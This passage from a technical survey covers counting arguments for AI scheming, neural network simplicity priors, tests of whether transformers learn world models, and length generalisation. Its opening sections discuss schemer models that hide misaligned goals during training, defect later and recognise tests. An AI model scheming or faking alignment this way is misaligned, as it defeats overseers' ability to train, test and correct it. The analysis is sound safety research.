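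Step 3 already needs a measure, since the space of possible goals seems infinite. Carlsmith uses "count" loosely to refer to such a measure.

Carlsmith does not accept the move from step 3 to step 4 as it stands. Training may not select the most numerous kind of goal, just as a diner who prefers Mexican food may still choose a Mexican restaurant in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. A large majority can also be easy to overcome. Suppose schemer-like goals outnumber the others by 2^100 to 1, and each training step at least halves the set of goals still in contention. A hundred extra steps would offset the difference, and a very large training run has many more steps than that.

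Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, though he calls it unprincipled and informal. Its only claim is that a model could end up as a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

### The objection from overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope) objects that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. A network that generalises has to give particular answers on new inputs, while one that merely memorises its training data can give any answers. Far more functions therefore memorise than generalise, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to find one that memorises.

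Their example is a network trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. About 10^430,096,561 of these fit the 992 training examples. A function chosen uniformly from those would have an expected accuracy of 1/19,999, or 0.005%, on new problems. But real networks generalise on this task. Larger networks, which can represent more functions, usually generalise better than small ones.

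Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Carlsmith compares four types of model that score well, so indifference between types makes a schemer 25% likely. Indifference between "schemer" and "not a schemer" makes it 50%, and indifference between individual goals makes it nearly certain. (Theorems about "most" reward functions depend on a measure in the same way.)

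The essay concludes that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The overfitting example doesn't support a number that low, because it removes one reason to expect schemers without showing that training avoids them. Belrose and Pope briefly suggest that training does avoid them, because networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But a useful assistant also has to react sharply to small cues, such as the word "not" in an instruction, so their argument depends heavily on how strong this bias is in large models.

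### Counting programs instead of functions

A common reply is that the argument should count programs or parameter settings, not functions. Suppose programs are 100 bits long, and the computer ignores any bits after the end of the working code. A function that needs 20 bits of code leaves 80 free, so 2^80 programs compute it. A function that needs 90 bits has only 2^10 programs. A program chosen at random is then 2^70 times as likely to compute the simpler function, whereas counting functions would give the two equal weight. With this measure, counting no longer implies that networks must memorise.

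In a comment under the essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of looking at the same thing. A long list of possible goals can correspond to one short specification, "the goal is" followed by random bits. For a capable schemer, almost any goal would fit the training data, because giving the right answers would serve that goal.

Other commenters disagreed about how much the number of options matters once they have unequal weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, nearly every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is near 0.6. One defender of the counting argument replied that misaligned goals would outweigh the intended ones on any reasonable measure, but did not calculate this for any particular measure.

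A small experiment by Langosco and colleagues, cited in the same discussion, gives some reason for doubt. They trained a game-playing agent on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, and it learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a few per cent of the training levels fixed this. Many strange rules would also have fitted the new levels, but the agent learned the intended one. Byrnes answers that such agents are far too weak to scheme, so the experiment can't show which goals training would produce in a model capable of scheming.

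Simplicity might also favour schemers directly, because they can have very simple goals. Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "simple". One is the length of a program that reproduces the network's algorithm, which depends on the programming language. Another is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. This measure is less arbitrary, and it plausibly affects reward, since the network can use any parameters it saves for something else. If "simple" just means "probable in advance", saying that training favours simple models adds nothing.

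Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. The real saving is probably much smaller, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it. Scheming also requires extra reasoning, such as working out when to defect, which may outweigh the saving.

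### The measure that training induces

Developers set a network's weights at random before training, and the probability of getting each function this way is a natural measure over functions. Some functions are much more likely than others. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) calls this probability the function's prior, P(f). If we draw random weights repeatedly and keep only the networks that make no errors on the training set S, we get a function f that fits S with probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total prior of all the functions that fit. For example, if three functions fit and have priors of 0.0009, 0.00009 and 0.00001, we get them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time.

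Actual training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, which adjusts the weights on one small batch of examples at a time. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) gave early evidence that SGD arrives at individual functions about as often as random sampling would. Mingard and colleagues tested this more widely by training between 10,000 and a million networks for each experiment, on tasks such as classifying images and film reviews, and counting how often each function appeared. They estimated the random-sampling probabilities with a mathematical approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

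The two sets of probabilities correlated closely across several architectures and variants of SGD. Among functions that fitted the training data, the random-sampling probability varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a tiny fraction of functions, which were simple and had low error, accounted for most of the total probability. The bias therefore seems to come mainly from how weights map to functions, and less from SGD itself. Counting functions goes wrong because each function that memorises takes up a minute share of the possible weights, even if such functions are more numerous.

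Whether "simple" adds anything here depends on how one measures simplicity. Carlsmith suspects that the Levin bound, a theoretical result often cited in favour of simplicity, is close to vacuous, because one can always give short codes to the functions that are already likely. The experiments avoid this problem by using independent measures, such as how well a function's list of outputs compresses. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) adds that researchers often choose such measures because they are concrete, though other definitions of simplicity are possible.

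Later attempts to sample networks directly gave conflicting results, which Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) set out to reconcile in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network made no training errors, and these networks generalised worse than networks trained with SGD. This method is so slow that they could use at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues used more data and a technique from molecular physics, and found that in many models most of the low-loss weights generalised about as well as SGD's solutions, or better.

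Pakman and colleagues studied the range in between, with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images of digits or clothing. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy by using a random walk that increasingly avoided combinations it had already visited often. SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, so the training method itself seems to matter more on small datasets.

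Theory supports part of this account. According to *Deep lifts* (2026), Buzaglo and colleagues showed that randomly sampled networks generalise when the data contain no errors and a network of the same kind could have produced them. *Deep lifts* itself studies networks sampled uniformly from those that fit the data.

The bias towards simplicity depends on the architecture, though, and isn't always helpful. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes networks whose specially designed activation functions make them favour complex functions. It also cites a finding that transformers prefer simplicity so strongly that they fail to learn the right rule from some constructed noisy datasets.

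### What would support the missing premise

The counting argument assumes that training gives schemers as a group more weight than all the other models that score well. These measurements neither support that assumption nor rule it out. Mingard and colleagues treat two networks as the same function if they give the same labels on the training and test sets, so a schemer that behaved perfectly on every test input would count as the same function as an honest model. The overfitting objection has a similar gap, because a schemer could generalise very well without overfitting, pursuing the same hidden goal in training and afterwards.

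The starting weights also differ. Mingard and colleagues measured a prior over random weights, but developers usually train an assistant's behaviour into a model already trained on a vast amount of text. The relevant measure would have to start from that model's weights.

Researchers could get better evidence by extending the approach of Ahuja and colleagues. They could train many models on tasks that reward an intended goal and a rival long-term goal equally, then count how often each goal appears on inputs where the two lead to different behaviour. They would need to choose a measure beforehand and check whether it predicted the split across datasets and model sizes, including cases where the unwanted goal is simpler. The premise would gain support if rival goals appeared often and the measure predicted when, and lose support if they were rare or vanished after a few contrary examples,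 as the agent's habit of going right did. The hardest part would be extending the results to models that can recognise a test, because a schemer could then hide the difference.

Any such measure might also miss the effect of the order in which a model learns things. If SGD behaves like random sampling, only the final models matter. Carlsmith guesses that the order does matter, and that a direct comparison of finished models would favour non-schemers because scheming requires extra reasoning. On this view, a schemer would most likely arise when a model happens to acquire a suitable goal early in training and then protects it by scoring well.

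## What it means for a model to track the state of the world

The counting argument for scheming applies only to models that understand their situation. People often express this by saying that a system "has a world model" and does more than repeat patterns from its training data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a common use of the phrase in research on sequence models. It refers to a simple mapping from a network's activations to states of the world, such as the position on a game board. That use leaves open what a state is and how to tell from a model's behaviour whether it tracks one.

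### States as sets of continuations

In formal language theory, two histories are in the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. In the earlier example of strings with an even number of b's, the histories "b" and "aba" are in the same state because any continuation that gives one an even number of b's does the same for the other. The histories "b" and "bb" are in different states because adding one more "b" gives the first an even number of b's but the second an odd number.

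By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can recognise a language if and only if the language's histories fall into finitely many states in this sense. The smallest such DFA has exactly one state for each group of histories, and for any two of its states, there is a continuation that it accepts from one and rejects from the other. No DFA recognises the language of balanced parentheses, because every depth of nesting is a separate state and depth has no limit. For example, the string ")))" completes "(((" but not "((".

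The Myhill–Nerode theorem allows continuations of any length as tests. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, proves a counterpart for observers with limited memory and a limited number of steps. For any fixed set of such observers, there is a unique smallest description of the environment that merges all the histories none of them can tell apart. Removing observers from the set can merge more histories but cannot separate any that were already merged. Whether two histories count as the same therefore depends on the observers, and short tests can support only a coarse description.

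### Why legal next moves are weak evidence

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) define what it means for a model to recover a world. They assume that the world is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) in which a history is valid until it includes an illegal move. A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a small threshold. The model recovers the DFA if, for every state and every history that leads there, it allows exactly the continuations that the DFA accepts from that state. Beyond the threshold, the definition ignores how likely the continuations are.

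"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proves that a model recovers the underlying deterministic finite automaton (DFA) if and only if, after every valid history, it allows every valid next token and no others. This equivalence holds only for perfect prediction. A model can come very close to perfect without tracking any state, so the result does not justify the common test of checking how often a model's top prediction is a legal move.

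"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses the example of cumulative Connect-4. Two players drop disks into a grid with seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column, so the state is the number of disks in each column. Suppose a model ignores the board and gives each column a probability of 1/7 on every turn. If each column can hold up to 1,000 disks, it has 1,001 possible counts, and all but one leave room for another disk. The share of states with no full column is therefore (1,000/1,001)^7, or about 99.3%. Every move is legal in those states, so the model always gives a valid next move in them.

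Telling two states apart can require long tests. Suppose each column of a game board holds 1,000 disks, and two boards are empty except for column 1, which has 990 disks on the first board and 995 on the second. Every sequence of up to five moves is legal on both boards, but six drops into column 1 are legal only on the first. Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that both states accept the interior. The boundary consists of continuations that the first state accepts and the second rejects only at the last move. When the interior is large, most tests don't distinguish the two states.

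They propose two metrics based on the boundary:

- **Compression** takes two histories that lead to the same state, such as the same disks dropped in a different order. There should be no boundary between them, so the model fails if it allows any continuation after one history that it rules out after the other.
- **Distinction** takes two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model gets right, by allowing a continuation after the first history and ruling it out after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that is correct.

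The model that ignores the board passes every compression test because it treats all histories alike, but its recall is zero. A model that treated every history as unique would fail the compression tests instead.

### The Manhattan taxi experiment

The main experiment used directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination, the compass direction of each move and a marker for the end of the ride. What can legally come next depends on the taxi's location and destination, so the DFA has about 21 million states.

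Vafa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. For new pairs of origin and destination, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-paths model were as short as possible. The researchers also fitted a linear probe, a linear formula that predicts something from a network's activations, and it usually predicted the taxi's current intersection correctly.

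| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 100% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, and no model was perfect. The random-walk model could tell different states apart, but half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same state alike. Its compression score was 100% when the test covered only the next turn.

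The compression test is strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations that the model allowed after one of two histories, using a 1% threshold for each turn. Any turn below the threshold after the other history counted as a failure. A model could fail by giving a turn a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other, even though the difference would hardly affect its routes.

To test whether the failures mattered in practice, they replaced some of the model's turns with other legal ones, always leaving a possible route to the destination. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-paths model fell from 99% to about two-thirds. With half replaced, it fell to zero. For the random-walk model, 97% of routes were still valid when half the turns were replaced at random. With three-quarters replaced, this fell to 74%, or to 51% if the replacement was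 always the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

They also drew the map implied by each model's routes, adding a false street only when a route required one. The random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true street map.

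In Othello, whether a transformer learned a world model depended on its training data. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers that did similarly well on the older tests. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall, while the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and 1.00. When the researchers replaced 1% of moves with other legal ones, the championship model completed only about two-thirds of its games without an illegal move. The synthetic model completed at least 96% even with half the moves replaced. Strong players avoid most legal moves, which may be why their games are a poor guide to the rules.

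They found a similar gap in large language models solving puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely, but it scored only 0.21 for compression, because it often accepted a further clue after one set of statements and rejected the same clue after an equivalent set.

### What later work found inside the taxi model

Some of the failure may have come from short training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the same random walks for six passes instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. With ordinary next-token training, the model then had a compression score of 0.65 and produced valid routes 85% of the time with random detours at three-quarters of the turns.

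The paper's own method, NextLat, adds a second task. A small extra network learns to predict the transformer's next hidden state (its final-layer activations) from the current hidden state and the next token. An ordinary transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so its training does little to encourage a compact summary of the past. The extra task encourages the model to form one. The paper proves that if a model performs both tasks perfectly, its hidden state contains everything in the history that is relevant to the future. In practice, the compression score rose to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under detours rose to 95%. Another method in the same comparison scored only 0.32 for compression but produced 87% valid routes under detours, so the two measures don't always rise together.

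In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the original random-walk model and found an accurate map. They averaged the activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average to get one direction in activation space per intersection. Using these directions, they identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

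They then tested whether the model used this information. With the taxi one move from its destination, they edited the activations to encode a different intersection, from which a different move would reach the same destination. The model chose the correct move for the encoded intersection in 93% of 200 trials. It never chose that move without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they encoded a random intersection instead. They also found evidence that the model represents streets. When they encoded an intersection and supplied a move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets.

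Their explanation for the illegal turns is that the model has a good map but sometimes misidentifies the taxi's position on it. The model represents each of 4,516 intersections as a direction in its activation space. These directions overlap because they occupy a small part of that space, with 90% of their variation in 244 dimensions. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for a different one can be stronger, and the model makes a move that would be legal there. The correct signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such positions make up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides, but 5.4% of those in the routes used to draw the maps. Many of these errors don't lead to illegal moves, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions.

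The compression failures have a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories and found that the model encoded the correct shared intersection after both histories in all of them, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the histories the same but moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the correct intersection could still be read from the model 99.8% of the time. The score therefore depends heavily on how difficult the rest of the ride is.

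The model still did not recover the DFA as Vafa and colleagues define recovery, and it still breaks down under heavy detours. The new evidence undermines only the further inference that its internal map is incoherent. But losing track of its position may not be the model's only problem. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every move, compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. The model trained on exact shortest paths also seems to have a poor map, since the same method reached 90% accuracy at only 12.7% of its intersections.

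"Has a world model" can therefore mean that a model behaves as if it tracked the state, or that it contains a usable representation of the state. The random-walk model contains such a representation but does not behave as if it tracked the state. An argument that a system will act reliably in new conditions requires that behaviour, whereas an argument that it could recognise a test requires only that it represent enough of the state, even if it uses the information unreliably.

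### Belief states

A DFA describes a world in which the history determines the state. More often, an observer can't be sure of the state, as in a hidden Markov process. Such a process has a set of hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The observer sees the tokens but not the states. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far.

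Suppose an observer assigns probability b(i) to the process being in state i, and a process in state i has probability T(i, x, j) of emitting token x and moving to state j. After seeing x, the observer updates the probability of state j to the sum over i of b(i) × T(i, x, j), divided by the total of these sums over all j. This update combines Bayes' rule with the move to the next state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. It has three hidden states, named here Zero, One and Random after what the process emits next. Suppose an observer gives each state a probability of 1/3 and then sees a 1. This rules out Zero. One always emits a 1, so its weight stays at 1/3, while Random does so half the time, so its weight falls to 1/6. Dividing by the total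 of 1/2 gives 2/3 for One and 1/3 for Random. The process has also moved on a step, from One to Random or from Random to Zero, so the new belief is 2/3 Random and 1/3 Zero. If the next token is 0, the same calculation gives 1/2 Zero and 1/2 One.

After either "10" or "01", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after "01" the observer knows that the process is in Random, so the token after next must be 0, while after "10" it is 0 only a quarter of the time. The two histories give the same prediction for the next token but lead to different belief states.

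Histories with the same belief state give every continuation the same probability, just as histories with the same Myhill–Nerode state have the same legal continuations. Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, studies how these beliefs change as an observer sees more tokens. It implies that a recurrent network (one that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token) can predict each next token as well as possible only if its memory holds everything in the past that is relevant to the whole future. This is because a distinction between histories that doesn't affect the next token may affect a later one, and the network can't recover that distinction once it is lost.

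Transformers can access earlier tokens directly, so the result doesn't automatically apply to them. Shai and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and predicted that a linear map from a transformer's activations to belief states would reproduce the geometric arrangement of those states. This prediction is more specific than the claim that a model "understands" its data because it gives researchers a shape to look for.

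### Finding the predicted shape

They tested the prediction on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits A, B or C. A belief over the three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. If an observer starts with equal probabilities and sees A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B follows, it becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). All the beliefs an observer can reach this way form a fractal.

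Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences and examined its residual stream, in which each position has a list of numbers that every layer adds its output to. Using linear regression, they found a plane in this 64-dimensional space on which the activations closely reproduced the fractal. The fit held on the 80% of inputs left out of the regression, and it improved gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone had not produced the fractal.

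Mess3 can't show whether the network stores more than its next-token predictions, because different beliefs about Mess3 always give different predictions. A second experiment used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). For distances between next-token predictions, R² was only 0.31. The whole arrangement appeared only in the combined activations of all layers, not in any single layer.

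A transformer doesn't have to represent beliefs linearly to predict well. Rick Goldstein built one by hand that solves the three-bit task without a linear representation, so finding that representation in trained transformers is evidence about what training produces.

The prediction is testable because the researchers chose the process and could calculate the correct beliefs. With unlimited hidden states, a hidden Markov process can describe any training data, so that description alone rules nothing out. Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for natural language. Those beliefs would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could hold them only in compressed form.

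### How attention builds beliefs

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but attention processes all earlier tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how small transformers trained on Mess3 handle this mismatch. Attention in effect starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token. The corrections shrink with each step back by a constant factor, which is 0.85 for the version of Mess3 described above.

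The result is only an approximation, because the right correction for one token depends on the others. For the history AB, adding the two corrections gives about (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), while the true belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The points that attention produces also form a fractal, but with a visibly different shape. The MLP that follows turns it into something close to the fractal of true beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues derived the attention pattern and the intermediate shape from the process's probabilities, and both matched the trained network. Here the theory explains the final fractal and part of the mechanism that produces it, though only for a very simple process.

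A model can need many dimensions to represent beliefs about several things at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), the training data combined five small processes into a single stream of tokens. Tracking every combination of their hidden states takes 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes two dimensions per process, or ten in total. When the processes were independent, tracking them separately lost no information, and 95% of the variation in the trained network's activations lay in 11 dimensions.

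The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This made the correct beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so tracking each process separately lost information. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions first and expanded only later in training. This is an inductive bias towards treating the world as made of independent parts. It also suggests one way a model's picture of the world could be wrong, since a network that stopped at this stage would miss connections between the parts.

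### From readable beliefs to used beliefs

A probe can succeed even when training has contributed little. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) trained 15 transformers on hidden Markov processes at three levels of difficulty, and all the transformers came close to the best possible predictions. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78 at the three levels. But they did not reliably outperform probes fitted to an untrained transformer, and a simple baseline that used only the last four tokens did as well or better. A network with random weights still carries information about recent tokens, and a regression can turn that into a rough belief. This effect can't fully explain the fit that Shai and colleagues (2024) found, because that fit improved with training. But a high R² by itself shows only that the information is available. The same would apply to a probe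 that seemed to detect a model's belief that it was being tested.

Interventions provide better evidence than probes alone. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint output of two simple automata, or "agents", that respond to each other. Linear probes recovered the correct belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief a different history would have produced. This closed about 98% of the gap between the predictions expected if the edit had no effect and those implied by the new belief. This kind of steering did not work for every process they tried.

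Any pair of intertwined sequences can provably be described as the output of two agents responding to each other, so the fit of such a description is no evidence that agents produced the data. The description is useful when it needs fewer dimensions than the alternatives.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six open language models that had not been trained on the hidden Markov processes used in the tests. Each prompt contained 20,000 tokens of output from one of 40 such processes, and the models gradually learned to predict it. Linear probes then recovered the correct beliefs, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Some of this fit was not specific to the processes, since for most of them R² was also surprisingly high on sequences in which each token depended at most on the previous one, though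 it was usually higher on the real sequences.

When the researchers wrote a different belief into the activations at the last ten positions, the models' predictions shifted towards those that the new belief implies. Writing in a random belief had no such effect. But a belief state contains the next-token prediction as a linear component, so changing that component alone might explain the shift. Balcells and colleagues changed the rest of the belief without changing the current prediction, and detected the change in later layers. Whether this change affects the prediction of later tokens is unresolved.

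A method other than belief-tracking may also explain these models' predictions better. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, likewise found that replacing beliefs could steer a language model's output, but in early layers, how easily a belief could be read was a poor guide to its causal effect. Of the algorithms they compared, a "soft n-gram" had the representation with the strongest causal effect (n-gram methods predict from short runs of tokens). A good predictor of this kind and an exact belief-tracker would give nearly the same answers over much of the data. Researchers could distinguish them by testing histories that end in the same run of tokens but lead to different beliefs.

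## Which rules transformers carry over to longer inputs

One common untested condition is an input longer than any in the network's training data. Researchers call correct performance on such inputs length generalisation. People informally expect a network to apply simple rules correctly to longer inputs but to fail on complicated ones.

That expectation fails if simplicity means needing few states. PARITY, which checks whether a string has an even number of b's, needs only two states, yet transformers trained on short strings typically fail on longer ones. They do succeed on longer strings for MAJORITY, which checks whether a string has at least as many 1s as 0s. No finite automaton can perform this task, because it has infinitely many Myhill–Nerode states, one for each possible lead of one symbol over the other.

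Formal work distinguishes what a transformer can express from what it learns. A transformer can express a rule if some setting of its weights computes the right answers, but training may not find a setting that also works on longer inputs.

### Shortcuts that work at one length

A recurrent network can run an automaton by updating its memory once per symbol. A transformer usually has far fewer layers than its input has symbols, so it can't use a separate layer for each step. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that it can still run an automaton. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the input.

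One kind of shortcut merges steps in pairs. In PARITY, any two consecutive symbols can be combined into one instruction to keep or switch the state, since switching twice is the same as keeping. The first round merges neighbouring instructions, and each later round merges the results of the one before, so seven rounds cover 100 symbols. The method works for every finite automaton, and the depth it needs is proportional to the logarithm of the input length.

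Many automata have shortcuts whose depth doesn't depend on the input's length. A single layer is enough for PARITY, because attention can count the b's and the MLP can then work out whether the count is even. Liu and colleagues proved that constant depth is enough for all "solvable" automata. Their proof uses a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to break these automata down into small memory units and counters that wrap round like a clock. The exceptions are automata whose moves generate non-solvable groups, such as the group of all rearrangements of five objects. Constant depth is impossible for those if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true.

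Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on strings of 100 symbols from 19 automata. For every finite automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind. The models did much worse on other kinds of string. On PARITY, accuracy fell when the share of b's moved away from one-half, and it fell sharply on longer strings. A recurrent network kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

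A shortcut that counts b's would explain these failures. The automaton has to store only "even" or "odd", but the shortcut computes a count, and the MLP has to learn separately which counts are even. A random string of 100 symbols has about 50 b's, and a million such strings would probably include none with more than 75. The network therefore learns nothing in training about a string with 90 b's, even though it is no longer than the training strings. Longer inputs are risky partly because they produce counts that did not appear in training.

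Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by training a transformer to write out the state after each symbol and to favour recent tokens. The transformer then learned the step-by-step solution, which carried over to longer inputs.

Transformers also have trouble with the memory unit. Its simplest form, the flip-flop, stores one bit. The symbols "a" and "b" each set the bit, "e" leaves it unchanged, and the task is to report whether "a" or "b" came last. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), by the same five researchers, proves that small transformers can express this task but reports that trained ones fail to extend it to longer inputs. One cause it analyses is that attention becomes diluted. An attention head divides a total weight of 1 among all positions, so if the right position scores 5 points higher than every other, it gets 75% of the weight among 50 positions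 but only 23% among 500.

### Programs that count

C-RASP is a small programming language, based on counting, for describing computations that transformers can perform. Each line of a program computes a truth value or a whole number at every position in the input string. A line can check which symbol is at that position, or count the positions so far where an earlier line is true. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, choose between two counts, and combine truth values with "and" and "not". The program accepts the string if its last line is true at the last position.

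MAJORITY takes three lines:

1. ones(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold a 1
2. zeros(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold a 0
3. accept(i) = true if ones(i) ≥ zeros(i)

On the string "01101", the program computes these values and accepts:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| zeros | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
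| accept | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A transformer can run this program with attention heads that attend equally to every position. One head computes the share of 1s, another computes the share of 0s, and an MLP compares the two shares. No line of the program refers to the string's length, so the program is the same for every length.

A count can also depend on other counts. To recognise balanced parentheses, a program marks every position where the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones, then counts the marks. It accepts if there are no marks and the total numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal.

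Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, added two limited uses of position to C-RASP. A program may check whether a position fits a repeating pattern, such as being even, and it may look a fixed distance back. With these additions, a program can recognise even-length strings of a's, which plain C-RASP can't.

Huang and colleagues proved that even the extended language can't express PARITY or the flip-flop. A program can count the b's, but it has no operation for testing whether a count is even. For the flip-flop, it can count the a's and b's, but the most recent a or b may be further back than any fixed distance.

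### A guarantee for an idealised learner

Huang and colleagues used an idealised procedure to connect C-RASP to learning. For each length n, the learner sees the correct output for every possible string of up to n/2 symbols. It then picks a transformer that can take up to n symbols, reproduces all these outputs, and has almost the lowest possible complexity score. The score adds up the numbers of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and the strength of the attention that depends only on position.

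They proved that if a C-RASP program can perform the task, the procedure succeeds for every n above some length N0. The transformer it chooses is then right on all strings of up to n symbols, twice the length it was trained on.

The proof depends on the number of candidate algorithms being finite. Because one program works at every length, the complexity score never has to exceed a fixed bound, and only finitely many algorithms score within that bound. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some finite string. Once the training strings are long enough to include a mistake by each wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain.

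The theorem is less informative about tasks outside C-RASP. It exactly characterises a class called limit transformers, which includes every C-RASP program and perhaps more. For a task outside this class, the complexity score keeps growing as the strings get longer, and generalisation fails if the test strings are long enough compared with the training strings, though it might still succeed from length n/2 to length n.

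A task can be shown to lie outside the class by splitting a string of 2N symbols in half. A limit transformer can process the second half using an amount of information about the first half that grows only with log N. Copying an arbitrary string requires information that grows with N, so it is outside the class, as is adding numbers of any length. Copying a string without repeated symbols is just as simple to state, but it is inside the class and extends to longer inputs, because the network can look up where the current symbol occurred before and output the symbol that came next.

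Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. The results matched the predictions on eight algorithmic problems. They also studied 17 regular languages (those that a DFA can recognise), finding programs for 13 and proving that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to the longer inputs only on the 13 languages with programs.

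### Two nearly identical languages

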